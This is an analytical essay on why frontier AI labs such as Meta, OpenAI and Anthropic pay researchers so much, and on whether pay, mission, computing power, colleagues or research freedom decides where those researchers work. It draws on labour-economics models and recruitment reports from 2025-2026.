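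Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Meta for researchers, agreed that Meta's offers made financial sense. In the podcast interview *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), he said that $100 million over four years was "actually pretty cheap compared to the value created to the business". He gave the example of the inference stack, the software and hardware that run a finished model for customers. If a lab spends $5 billion a year on inference, a 1% gain in efficiency saves $50 million, twice the yearly cost of such a package. Mann put the whole industry's capital spending at about $300 billion a year, roughly doubling annually, and said $100 million was tiny by comparison. He had little reason to defend a rival's hiring, and he said he wouldn't want such an offer himself.

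### The economics of superstars

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981) why a few performers earn vastly more than others who are nearly as good. Audiences don't see several mediocre concerts as a good substitute for one excellent one, and technology lets one performer serve an enormous audience at little extra cost. If a recording of the best soprano costs the same as a recording of the tenth best, most people buy the best, so a slight difference in skill becomes a large difference in income.

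AI research has both features. Once a lab finds a better training method, it can use it on every chip it owns. And a dozen researchers who partly understand why a training run is failing may not be able to replace one who fully understands it.

Rosen's performers sell to the public, whereas a researcher sells her work to one employer at a time. Her position is closer to that of a chief executive, the subject of a model by Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). In its basic form, an executive of talent T adds S × C × T to the value of a company of size S, where C measures how much talent matters. Each company picks the executive for whom this gain exceeds the pay by the most. The same talent adds more at a bigger company, so bigger companies outbid smaller ones, and the best executive ends up running the largest firm. Pay settles where a slightly better executive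 costs exactly as much extra as she adds:

w′(n) = C × S(n) × T′(n)

Here n is the rank of both the company and its executive, w is pay, and the primes denote the change from one rank to the next.

Gabaix and Landier fitted the model to American data and found that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, even though the most talented earns over 500% more. At a company worth $500 billion, 0.016% is $80 million.

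The same logic applies to labs. Suppose one researcher can make a lab's computing 1% more productive and another can manage 0.9%. The difference is worth $70 million a year to a lab that spends $70 billion a year on computing, and $7 million to one that spends $7 billion. If only these two labs are bidding, the large one can win the better researcher with a premium of just over $7 million and keep most of the gain. If another lab that spends $70 billion joins in, the two large labs can push the premium up to nearly $70 million. A researcher's pay therefore depends on how many rich employers want her as well as on how good she is. That fits what happened in 2025, when Meta had become desperate to hire researchers, though they were not suddenly more talented than the year before.

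Executive pay has changed much as the model implies. In the United States, it and the market value of large companies both rose sixfold between 1980 and 2003. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, a later test by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, found that company values fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009 while chief executives' pay fell by 28%, and that both then recovered.

Meta's largest offers are harder to fit into this theory, which deals with average pay. Gabaix and Landier accept that the most extreme executive packages may have more to do with weak control by shareholders, and Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes. Gabaix and Landier's model also allows for contagion, where a few companies overpay and everyone else may have to pay much more to compete. OpenAI and Google were partly reacting to their rivals' offers when they raised pay, so their raises don't confirm that researchers are worth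 the money.

### How little a researcher has to add

Meta (2026) reported capital expenditure of $72.2 billion for 2025, so a researcher who costs $50 million a year pays for herself if she makes everything that money bought about 0.07% more useful. Meta forecast capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026), and spending that much would roughly halve the required improvement.

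But capital expenditure is a generous measure. It includes buildings, networks and the servers that choose advertisements, many of which a researcher on language models will never affect. It also pays for equipment that lasts several years. Depreciation and amortisation, which spread the cost of long-lived assets over the years they are in use, came to $18.6 billion in 2025. The table shows how the break-even point changes with the measure used. Meta doesn't publish the share of capital spending that the new recruits could affect, so the last row assumes it is only a tenth.

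| Yardstick | Amount | Gain needed from one researcher at $50 million | Gain needed from 50 such researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, 2025 | $72.2 billion | 0.07% | 3.5% |
| Capital spending, 2026 (middle of forecast) | $140 billion | 0.04% | 1.8% |
| Depreciation and amortisation, 2025 | $18.6 billion | 0.27% | 13% |
| A tenth of 2025 capital spending | $7.2 billion | 0.7% | 35% |

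Even the strictest figure for a single researcher is below the 1% in Mann's example. A team of 50 might need to deliver a 35% improvement, which is a lot to ask, though perhaps not too much if they replace a training method that has failed, as Llama 4's arguably had.

Zuckerberg was right that people cost Meta much less than machines. Stock pay for all of its nearly 79,000 employees came to $20.4 billion in 2025, a little over a quarter of capital spending. But Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told investors in July 2025 that pay would be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure, partly because the company would bear a full year's pay for people hired in 2025.

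### What the sum leaves out

The sum works only if someone can tell how much a researcher has added. Li said on the same call that Meta rigorously measured the returns on AI in its advertising and recommendation systems. She said generative AI was at a much earlier stage, and she didn't expect it to contribute much revenue in 2025 or 2026. So Meta made its largest offers in generative AI, where it was least able to measure results.

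If Zuckerberg is right about small teams, individual contributions are even harder to measure. When a model depends on 50 people who each understand the whole system, and one weak member can hold back the rest, nobody can divide the result into individual shares. The data, the chips and months of other people's work all contribute to a successful training run, so nobody can prove or refute a claim that one recruit improved the result by 0.07%.

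The sum also leaves out what the lab would gain by hiring somebody else. Suppose one researcher costs $50 million a year and saves the lab $100 million, while another costs $5 million and saves it $80 million. The first saves twice her pay, but the lab gains only $50 million from hiring her, compared with $75 million from hiring the second. She would have to save more than $125 million to be the better choice.

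The gap between a top researcher and the next-best candidate depends on why top researchers are scarce. In *Superstars & Mediocrities*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Autor (2026) asks how much of the scarcity is due to a lack of talent and how much to employers failing to discover it. Evidence from China suggests that opportunity matters a good deal. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 2026 article on hiring at Chinese AI companies, quotes a headhunter who estimated that only about 200 people in the country could lead a large pre-training run. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and few companies have enough chips to give anyone experience of leading it. A lab that lets younger staff lead such runs can develop more of these people itself.

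ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seems to have done something similar. One of its employees said that its AI division keeps two teams of similar ability in some core research areas, so that if a rival hired one whole team, the other could carry on. If that is true, the next-best researcher at ByteDance is nearly as good as the best. But training replacements takes time, so a company that thinks it has only two or three years may reasonably prefer to hire experienced researchers.

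Competitive bidding also creates what economists call the winner's curse. If a researcher is worth $40 million a year to any of five labs, but none of them knows it, they might estimate her value at $20 million, $30 million, $40 million, $50 million and $60 million. The average is right, but the lab that guessed $60 million would win with a bid of just over $50 million and lose more than $10 million a year. The more bidders there are, the more the highest estimate is likely to exceed her true value. An experienced bidder allows for this by offering less than its estimate, but a company in a hurry may not.

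A researcher's current employer has seen her work up close, so its refusal to match an offer can be a warning that the offer is too high. Apple, for example, declined to match Meta's offer to Ruoming Pang. But an employer can also refuse for reasons unrelated to the researcher's ability. Mark Chen had given one such reason when he said OpenAI wouldn't keep people if doing so was unfair to their colleagues. A recruit may also be worth more to Meta than to a lab with fewer chips, in which case the highest bid isn't a mistake. Outsiders can't tell which explanation fits a given offer, so the winner's curse is only a reason to suspect that Meta overpaid.

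### Paying for know-how, and to weaken a rival

According to Wallstreetcn, some employers will pay a researcher more than her future work is likely to be worth because she brings her old lab's unpublished know-how, which Chinese researchers call a "recipe". A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, sometimes more than 100 million (about $14 million), so a recruit who can rule out two or three bad ideas may save her new employer several times her salary.

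The article gives the example of Zhou Chang, who had worked at Alibaba on pre-training for models that handle text, images and video. ByteDance hired him in 2024 for about ten million yuan a year. The article credits him with a rapid advance that became the basis for Seedance, ByteDance's successful video model. That may be true, but his contribution is as hard to separate from his colleagues' as it would be at Meta.

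Know-how is also difficult to keep. Some candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews, so a lab can learn some of those methods from people it never hires. A second recruit from the same team has less to add than the first. Recruits who leave take what they have learned to their next employer. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a Chinese commentary on researchers' pay, cites a count by the data firm People in AI of 778 research scientists who joined Meta in the twelve months to August 2026 and 785 who left. The figures come from LinkedIn profiles and are approximate, but they suggest that know-how was leaving Meta about as fast as it arrived.

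A company may also hire someone to keep her from a competitor. 宁明亮Seerning argues that this motive sets the highest salaries, because buyers consider how much they would lose if a rival hired the person. Suppose a researcher would add $40 million a year to either of two labs, and each would lose $25 million in business if she joined the other. Each can then justify paying up to $65 million, and if they bid against each other, she may earn much more than the $40 million she adds. The commentary calls the excess a "bottleneck premium" because it goes to whoever can relieve the industry's tightest constraint at the time. If the constraint shifts, the premium disappears, even though the researcher is as good as before.

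An employee of a large Chinese technology firm said the firm had identified a competitor's ten most important people and was trying to get all of them to leave. It would hire those who were willing to join and encourage the others to found start-ups, with help in finding investors.

Nobody has published a similar plan from Meta, and Zuckerberg told Lessin that the company was not trying to target anyone individually. Hiring researchers to keep them from a rival would also have been a poor investment for Meta in 2025. If hiring a key researcher away from OpenAI had damaged it, Google, Anthropic and xAI would have shared the benefit without paying for it. The strategy makes more sense when only two companies are competing.

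A famous recruit can also attract others. Advisor Perspectives' *Zuckerberg’s $100 Million AI Job Offers Are Paying Off*, a column from July 2025, argued that Meta's early hires had a halo effect, leading other top scientists to think its team had a real chance of reaching superintelligence first. If so, part of what Meta paid the early recruits was in effect advertising to later ones. But people who joined for this reason were choosing a team as well as a salary, so the stronger the effect was, the less the later moves show about pay alone.

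### Why researchers might take the money now

Axios reported in August 2026 that some researchers think they have limited time to earn a premium for their skills, because AI may eventually automate much of the work of developing new models. Their employers encourage the idea. Zuckerberg justified Meta's hiring partly by saying that AI systems had begun to improve themselves, and Mann said in his interview that he was not immune to being replaced either, and that "at some point, it's coming for all of us".

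Turning down a high offer costs a researcher a larger share of her potential extra earnings if she expects such offers to end soon. Suppose Meta offers her $40 million a year more than she earns now. If she expects such offers to continue for 20 years, staying another year in a job she likes costs her a twentieth of the extra money she could make in her career. If she expects them to stop after four years, it costs her a quarter, and she has more reason to insist on cash and on shares that vest quickly.

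Bidders could also run short of money before AI replaces anyone. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta's capital spending nearly doubled in a year, and that this spending and billions of dollars in legal settlements put pressure on its profits. Meta (2026) reported that its operating income in the third quarter of 2026 was 37% lower than a year earlier, and EconoTimes put its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, at minus $2.12 billion. If large computing budgets justify high pay, researchers' pay should fall when those budgets shrink.

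Many of the researchers Meta approached were already rich, but a guaranteed payment from another employer can still attract people who hold much of their wealth in one company's shares. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly wealthy technology workers, told Axios that clients with a great deal of equity ask "What if that changes" more often than one would think.

A researcher who expects AI to replace her doesn't always have reason to take the highest offer, though. If AI does take over the work, the profits will go to the owners of the successful labs, so she should want shares in the lab she thinks will win, even if another offers her more today. Axios found that some researchers did want equity in OpenAI or Anthropic before a possible listing. Mann also finds it hard to imagine that capitalism will look anything like it does now in 20 years, and someone who believes that has less reason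 to save for the distant future.

### What should happen if pay decides

If pay decides where researchers work, those with several offers should usually take the largest, and a high enough offer should win over someone who refused a lower one, as it did with Matt Deitke. Recruits should leave mainly after a large block of shares vests, when a fall in the share price makes their unvested shares less valuable, or when another lab offers more. Labs that refuse to match offers, as Anthropic did, should lose people to labs that pay more. Pay across the industry should rise and fall with spending on computing.

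Researchers who refuse much larger offers would be evidence against this view, as would recruits who give up large unvested sums to take jobs that pay less. But a refusal counts only if the researcher knew she was giving up money, and she may not think she is if she expects her private shares to rise sharply. The young Chinese researchers who told Wallstreetcn that they wanted "leverage" more than immediate cash don't count against the view either, because they accept less now to work on a leading model in the expectation that it will bring better offers later.

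If every refusal can be explained by hopes of future wealth, no choice could contradict the theory. A fair test requires valuing each offer at the time of the decision, with private shares at the price investors were then paying, and looking separately for evidence of what the researcher expected the shares to be worth later. The clearest counterexamples are people who turned down a fortune for work that had no prospect of making them rich.

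## The case that mission decides

In the summer of 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both argued that people who believe in their employer's mission will turn down higher pay elsewhere. If so, Meta's offers should have worked mainly on researchers who didn't care much about their lab's mission.

### Missionaries and mercenaries

Altman told OpenAI's researchers that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", called the industry as a whole "mission-oriented", and said Meta had missed its top choices and "had to go quite far down their list", according to Futurism's *Leaky Ship*. But he also appealed to the researchers' self-interest, telling them he saw "much, much more upside to OpenAI stock than Meta stock", TipRanks reported. Those who stayed may therefore have been motivated by the mission, or simply by the prospect of larger gains on OpenAI's shares.

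OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity. TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’* objected that OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure and its deals with the US Department of Defense suggested the same corporate ambitions as Meta's. OpenAI later disbanded the seven-person team it had set up in 2024 to promote the mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. This reveals little about individual researchers' beliefs, but anyone who had stayed for the mission had some reason to ask whether it had changed.

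Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a fuller argument on the Big Technology Podcast at the end of July. He said that Meta had hired far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, and that some of his staff "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2025). He had told all his staff that Anthropic would not respond to individual offers. If Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dartboard and hits your name", he said, you shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. He described alignment with the mission as "something that cannot be bought", said Meta was trying to buy it, and doubted that Meta's money would attract the most committed people.

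The fairness argument is partly about cost. Suppose a lab employs 100 equally able researchers at $5 million a year, and Meta offers ten of them $50 million. Matching those offers would cost an extra $450 million a year and leave the other 90 earning a tenth as much as colleagues no better than they are. Raising everyone to $50 million would add $4.5 billion a year, about as much as Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, according to the figure Amodei gave in the interview. Refusing to match costs nothing if the ten stay, and Amodei could refuse on principle only because he was confident that most of them would.

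Both men had a stake in what they were saying. Amodei told the same interviewer that Anthropic's pitch to investors was that its people could do for $100 million what others did for a billion. Admitting that those people might leave for a higher offer would have weakened that pitch. He also heard about the refusals from his own employees, who had little reason to tell him that they were waiting for their shares to rise. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept a larger share of its recent hires than its main rivals did, but that doesn't show why people stayed.

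### How Anthropic hires

Anthropic assigns each candidate a level that determines their pay, and it does not negotiate. Every candidate also has a culture interview with a nominated employee. One applicant told Axios' *Scoop* that the interviewer had asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script them, which could explain the difference.

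Accounts also differ on when Anthropic began asking the question. Two former employees said it had not always been part of the interview, and posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, suggest that interviewers were asking it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that the company has held culture interviews "since day one". These accounts could all be true if Anthropic added the question to those interviews later.

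An interview question is a weak test of commitment, because candidates can give a good answer without meaning it. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy with worthless stock, and thought the answer was poorly received. Now that the press has described the question, anyone who mainly wants the shares knows what to say. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for the interviews. The fixed offer is a better test, because a researcher who accepts it when a rival would pay more gives up money. It does not test commitment if Anthropic's offer is already the highest.

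Amodei says he spends a third or more of his time on Anthropic's culture, and he speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*). He also asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose it. He hopes that rivals will grow tired of hearing this and copy the practice (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*). That may improve how other labs behave, but the statements are weak evidence of why people join Anthropic, because recruits make them at their new boss's request.

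### Why a shared purpose can replace pay

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) explains why an employer with a mission can get good work for less money. In the paper's model, a worker carries out a project that either succeeds or fails. The chance of success equals her effort, *e*, a number between 0 and 1, and the effort costs her *e*²/2. Her employer can't observe her effort, so it pays her a bonus *b* if the project succeeds, on top of a small fixed wage, ignored here. Success is worth π to the employer. It also gives a worker who shares the mission satisfaction worth θ, which is zero for a worker who cares only about money.

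The worker chooses the effort that maximises *e*(*b* + θ) − *e*²/2, which gives

*e* = *b* + θ

A dollar's worth of satisfaction therefore produces as much effort as a dollar of bonus. The employer keeps π − *b* from each success, so it chooses the bonus that maximises (π − *b*)(*b* + θ). If no one else is trying to hire the worker, that bonus is

*b* = (π − θ)/2

or zero if she values success at least as much as the employer does.

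Suppose success is worth $60 million to a lab. The lab offers a $30 million bonus to a researcher who is indifferent to its mission, and she succeeds 30% of the time. It offers only $20 million to a researcher who herself values success at $20 million, and she succeeds 40% of the time. The second researcher costs less and succeeds more often, which is one way to make sense of Altman's slogan.

A rival can change this. Suppose another company, whose mission means nothing to either researcher, makes an offer worth *u* after subtracting the cost of the effort it demands. Once *u* is high enough to matter, the lab has to pay

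*b* = √(2*u*) − θ

to keep her. The table applies this to the two researchers.

| Value of the rival's offer | Bonus for an indifferent researcher | Bonus for a committed researcher |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | $30 million | $20 million |
| $18 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| $32 million | $80 million | $60 million |

The lab gains $60 million from a success, so it breaks even on keeping the indifferent researcher when the rival's offer is worth $18 million. It can keep the committed one until the offer reaches $32 million. Once the rival is bidding, her commitment saves the lab $20 million, however high the bidding goes. In this model, a rival can still lure away a committed researcher, but it has to pay more. Amodei's claim that a sense of mission can't be bought would hold only if researchers valued the mission at more than Meta was willing to pay, or refused to trade it for money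 at all.

Some evidence from American hospitals fits the model. Besley and Ghatak cite research showing that for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than non-profits do. As competition increased, non-profit hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to financial results. OpenAI's special award in August 2025, after Meta had begun bidding for its staff, looks like a similar response. But the hospital studies compare different institutions, whose managers may differ in more than their sense of mission.

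A researcher who cares about a cause could also take Meta's money and donate it. Besley and Ghatak argue that donating is an imperfect substitute for working on the cause, since the recipients may not use the money as the donor would like, and people may value doing the work themselves. Their argument is less convincing when the sums are this large. Someone who wants AI to be safe could earn $100 million at Meta and fund a lot of safety research, and she might reasonably think this does more good than staying at her lab.

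### When the mission changes

Researchers accept lower pay for a lab's mission only while they believe in what the lab is doing. Besley and Ghatak point out that an employer that might later abandon its mission will find it harder to recruit committed people, and that trustees or a non-profit constitution can reassure them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

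Anthropic's legal duty to strike a balance leaves it a good deal of freedom. In early 2026 it dropped a pledge not to train AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. It blamed competition and a lack of regulation, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and critics saw a retreat from the company's founding identity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

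Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue and part of its commercial lead for its mission. It lost government contracts, for instance, when it refused to let the US military use its technology without restrictions. But its Claude app then topped the US app charts, so Axios doubted that the refusal had cost it money overall. If mission decides where people work, researchers who think their lab has abandoned its purpose should leave even when it pays them well. Such departures would be better evidence than refusals of Meta's offers, which hopes for the share price could also explain.

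### Amodei's worry about new recruits

In July 2026 an unnamed source told Axios that Amodei worried that new recruits were joining Anthropic for the money. Many people online found this funny, and The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* quotes one who wrote, "Local man discovers economy." The engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out more seriously that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab. The story rests on one person's account of what Amodei thinks, though the question about worthless stock suggests that the company does worry about recruits' motives.

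High pay gives an employer good reason for this worry. Besley and Ghatak's basic model can't explain why, because employers in it know which workers share their mission. When employers don't know, lower pay can screen out workers who don't share it. Suppose a committed researcher would join a lab for $4 million a year, and an equally able colleague with no interest in the mission wants $8 million. An offer of $6 million would attract only the committed researcher, while $10 million would attract both, and the lab couldn't tell them apart.

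But low pay also keeps out some people the lab wants. A brilliant researcher who could earn $20 million elsewhere may care enough about the mission to join for $10 million, but not for $6 million. Raising pay therefore brings in some people who are less committed, some who are more able, and some who are both able and committed. Theory alone can't settle how many of each will come.

### What happens when a public-spirited job offers more

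Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues studied this trade-off in Zambia in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020). In 2010 the government was recruiting community health workers, a new civil service job, and wanted two for each of 167 rural communities in 48 districts. In half of the districts, chosen at random, recruitment posters advertised a chance to "boost your career" and listed jobs that recruits might move up to, such as nurse. In the other half, the posters opened with "Want to serve your community?" None of the posters mentioned pay, which the government had not yet set.

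The recruits then trained together for a year, and all learned about the same opportunities for promotion. They started work with the same incentives, so any difference in their performance should have come from the kind of people each poster attracted.

The career posters drew applicants who were more able on average but, as the government had feared, less motivated to help others. But the most able applicants were equally motivated to help others under both posters, and the selection panels hired mostly from this group. The people hired through the career posters were therefore more able and no less public-spirited. They made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings, and the share of underweight young children in their areas was 25% lower.

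Ashraf and colleagues explain the result by what applicants could have earned elsewhere. An able person gives up more by taking a modest public job, so she is likely to apply only if she cares about the work. Someone with worse prospects may apply just because it is a job. Ability and public spirit can therefore be correlated among the best applicants even if they are unrelated in the population.

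The Zambian experiment varied the career prospects that people saw, not their pay. Two other studies, which Ashraf and colleagues summarise, looked at earnings directly, with conflicting results. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) found that higher salaries for civil service jobs in Mexico attracted better-qualified candidates who were just as public-spirited. Deserranno (2019) studied a job at a charity that combined health promotion with commercial work, and found that the prospect of higher earnings discouraged public-spirited candidates from applying, perhaps because it made the job look more like sales than service. A frontier lab also combines a public purpose with a commercial product, so the charity may be a closer comparison than the Mexican civil service.

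### From health workers to millionaires

The Zambian result is reassuring for a lab that hires only the most able applicants, but only if those applicants could earn more elsewhere. That was true of an Anthropic researcher who turned down a larger offer from Meta in 2025. If Anthropic now pays the most, as Orosz suggested, an able researcher gives up no pay by joining, and her decision to apply is no evidence of her commitment. According to Fore, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million when the company listed in November 2026, which is unlikely to discourage people who are interested in money. So Amodei's worry is more reasonable than the jokes about it suggest.

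The two labour markets also differ in other ways. In Zambia just over half of the people qualified for the job were out of work or unpaid, whereas a leading AI researcher may have several offers at once. The health workers started on $290 a month and could hope to become nurses, who started on $530. Meta offered some people at least ten times what they were earning, and a result that holds when pay less than doubles may not hold when it rises tenfold. The experiments also studied job applicants, while Meta was trying to recruit people who already had jobs. Some of these people had joined their labs before pay became so high, and they are the most likely to have come for the mission.

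Researchers also disagree about what the mission should be. People who all want AI to go well can hold opposite views on which lab is likely to achieve that, or whether anyone should be building it at all, whereas nobody in Zambia objected to the goal of better-fed children. Besley and Ghatak's model allows for employers with different missions and workers who prefer one to another. A researcher who left OpenAI for Meta may have preferred Meta's plans, so Altman could not conclude from her departure that she was a mercenary.

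Wealth may make mission matter more to researchers than it did to the health workers. Besley and Ghatak assume that workers have no savings and that each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last. An extra $50 million would mean that a researcher with $1 million never had to work again, but it would change little about how a researcher with $100 million lives, so she might turn it down for a mission she cares about only moderately.

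## The case that computing power, colleagues and research freedom decide

Wealth may also make researchers choosier about their daily work. Someone who no longer needs money can hold out for the lab where she expects to do her best research, whether or not she admires its wider aims. Axios reported in 2026 that top researchers say they care deeply about access to computing power and the freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach. Noam Brown gave a similar reason for choosing OpenAI over higher-paying offers in 2023.

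### Chips per researcher

Mark Zuckerberg told Lessin that people he recruited to other parts of Meta used to ask how large their remit would be, while AI researchers wanted "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs", the chips that train AI models. He said Meta would have "by far the most compute per researcher" and that the press had underreported this as a reason for joining. Zuckerberg had an interest in playing down the money, but it is plausible that computing power attracted researchers, because they can't test most ideas without it.

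Suppose a lab has 200,000 chips and uses three-quarters of them to serve customers and train its main model. If 1,000 researchers share the other 50,000, each has 50. Suppose a smaller lab has 60,000 chips, keeps half of them for experiments and employs 100 researchers, so each has 300. An experiment that would take 6,000 days on one chip takes four months at the larger lab and 20 days at the smaller one. In a year, a researcher could run three such experiments at the larger lab and 18 at the smaller one.

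Chips can be a cheaper way to recruit than cash. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the extra 250 cost the smaller lab about $4.4 million a year. If a researcher would give up $10 million in pay to have them, the lab saves money and also gets the results of her extra experiments. But a high average number of chips per researcher doesn't help much if she needs 100,000 chips at once to test an idea. Only the larger lab could run that test, and only if its managers agreed to interrupt other work.

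*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of people who work on language technology, found that 57.4% had been unable to run experiments for lack of computing power. Researchers at small companies reported having among the fewest chips but the least trouble running experiments, perhaps because they chose problems that suited their equipment. The survey is good evidence that the shortage was common in 2023, but weak evidence that people would change jobs to escape it.

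### Colleagues

The easiest way to pick up a lab's unpublished know-how is to work beside people who have it. Good colleagues also catch mistakes and take on parts of projects too big for one person, so people who work well together often move together, as Lucas Beyer and his two Zurich colleagues did when they left OpenAI for Meta. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that research-minded people leaving Google DeepMind to start companies were "bringing some of their friends with them".

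A simple example shows how one departure can break up a team. Suppose each researcher on a team of eleven values working with each colleague at $1 million a year, and a rival offers them all a raise of $8.5 million. Nobody accepts, because each would lose colleagues worth $10 million to them. Then the rival pays one of them $11 million extra, and she leaves. Each of the others now has nine colleagues at the old lab and one at the new. Staying is worth $9 million, while moving is worth $9.5 million (the raise plus one colleague), so they start to leave for the original raise, and every departure makes the next one easier.

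If real teams behave at all like this, a lab has good reason to fight hard to keep a team's central members. The same attachment protects a lab with intact teams.

### Control over the research

A researcher with plenty of chips and excellent colleagues may still have to work on something she thinks is a mistake. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) worked out what an employer has to pay for that right to direct her, in a model that Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes, explains. A scientist would work for a wage *R* if she could always choose her own approach. There is a probability *α* that she will want to do what the employer wants anyway. If she doesn't, following orders costs her *z* in lost satisfaction. To take control in advance, the employer has to offer

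*w* = *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*

Suppose a researcher would work for $5 million a year with complete freedom, would give up $10 million a year to avoid unwanted work, and expects to agree with her lab about what to work on 80% of the time. The lab has to pay her $7 million a year. If it then turns to products that interest her less, and she expects to agree with it only 30% of the time, she needs $12 million. If her pay stays the same, the change is as bad for her as a $5 million pay cut.

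Employers may want control even if it means paying scientists more. Williams gives the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion if it gets through ten stages of research. At the last stage, a scientist who switches to a more interesting problem could cost the company billions, so her salary hardly matters. At the first stage, success still leaves nine stages to get through, so it makes sense to let scientists choose their own approach and pay them less. The more the finished product is worth, the earlier the employer should take control. ChatGPT showed in late 2022 how valuable a chatbot could be, and Williams's model implies that labs would then have directed their researchers more closely.

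### What scientists give up to publish

In the model, scientists will take lower pay for more freedom. This assumption is based on Scott Stern's "Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?" (2004), which measured how much less employers offered when they let scientists publish and pursue their own research.

Comparing different people's salaries can't easily show whether scientists accept lower pay in order to publish. Able scientists tend to earn more and also to get jobs where they can publish, so publishing may appear to go with higher pay even if each of them took a pay cut to do it. Stern avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job at leading universities and medical centres and looking for permanent jobs. Sixty-six of them had more than one offer, with 164 offers in total. For each offer, he recorded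 the base salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it encouraged it, and whether the scientist could continue her existing research.

Science-oriented jobs seemed to pay slightly more when Stern compared offers across different people, though the difference was not statistically significant. They paid markedly less when he compared offers made to the same person. Williams puts the discount at about 20%, though the underlying estimate, −0.19 in the logarithm of salary, works out to 17%. A biologist offered $100,000 by a secretive company could therefore expect an offer of $80,000 to $83,000 from a company that let her publish. The result was similar when Stern left out academic jobs. Jobs with better research colleagues and more choice of projects also tended to pay less.

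The discount may understate how much scientists value this freedom, because companies can benefit from open research too. Stern's wage equation, in slightly simplified notation, is

*w* = *γ*[*β* + (*φb* − *a*)*S*]

Here *γ* is the scientist's ability, *β* is the salary per unit of ability at a closed company, and *S* is 1 if the company takes part in open science and 0 otherwise. The company gains *b* from openness for each unit of ability, and the scientist can bargain for a share *φ* of that gain. She values openness at *a*. Suppose she has one unit of ability and would give up $30,000 a year to publish, while the company gains $20,000 from her publishing and passes half of that to her. Her salary is then only $20,000 lower than at a closed company.

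Sixty-six biologists are a small sample, and Stern measured only their starting salaries. They may also have accepted the discount because publishing papers would help them get better-paid jobs later. The discount is also small compared with Meta's offers. An AI researcher with the same preferences would choose $8 million a year from an open lab over $10 million from a closed one, but would join the closed lab if it offered $50 million.

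A few scientists may care about publishing much more than the average. For *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. Some would refuse to give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. In *The Price of Silence*, a related study, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in their publishing rules. Some regarded publishing as a burden.

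Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. They also cost more to hire even when they could publish, so a lab can't expect to get the best people cheaply just by letting them write papers. Sauermann and Roach still concluded that companies were unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish.

Frontier labs have recruited many top scientists while publishing less, so either their researchers have different preferences or the labs make up for the loss in other ways. *A taste for science* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) offers some support for both. Roach and Sauermann surveyed more than 400 doctoral students and found that those who preferred industry to academia cared less about independence, publishing and recognition from other scientists, and more about salary and access to resources. An AI researcher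 who joins a company for its chips fits this description well.

All of these studies covered scientists at the start of their careers, mostly outside AI. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) included a survey of 524 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences, but it covered which countries they might move to, not which employers they would choose. Recent job moves are therefore better evidence about AI researchers, even though the researchers rarely explain them in full.

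### Google DeepMind's change of purpose

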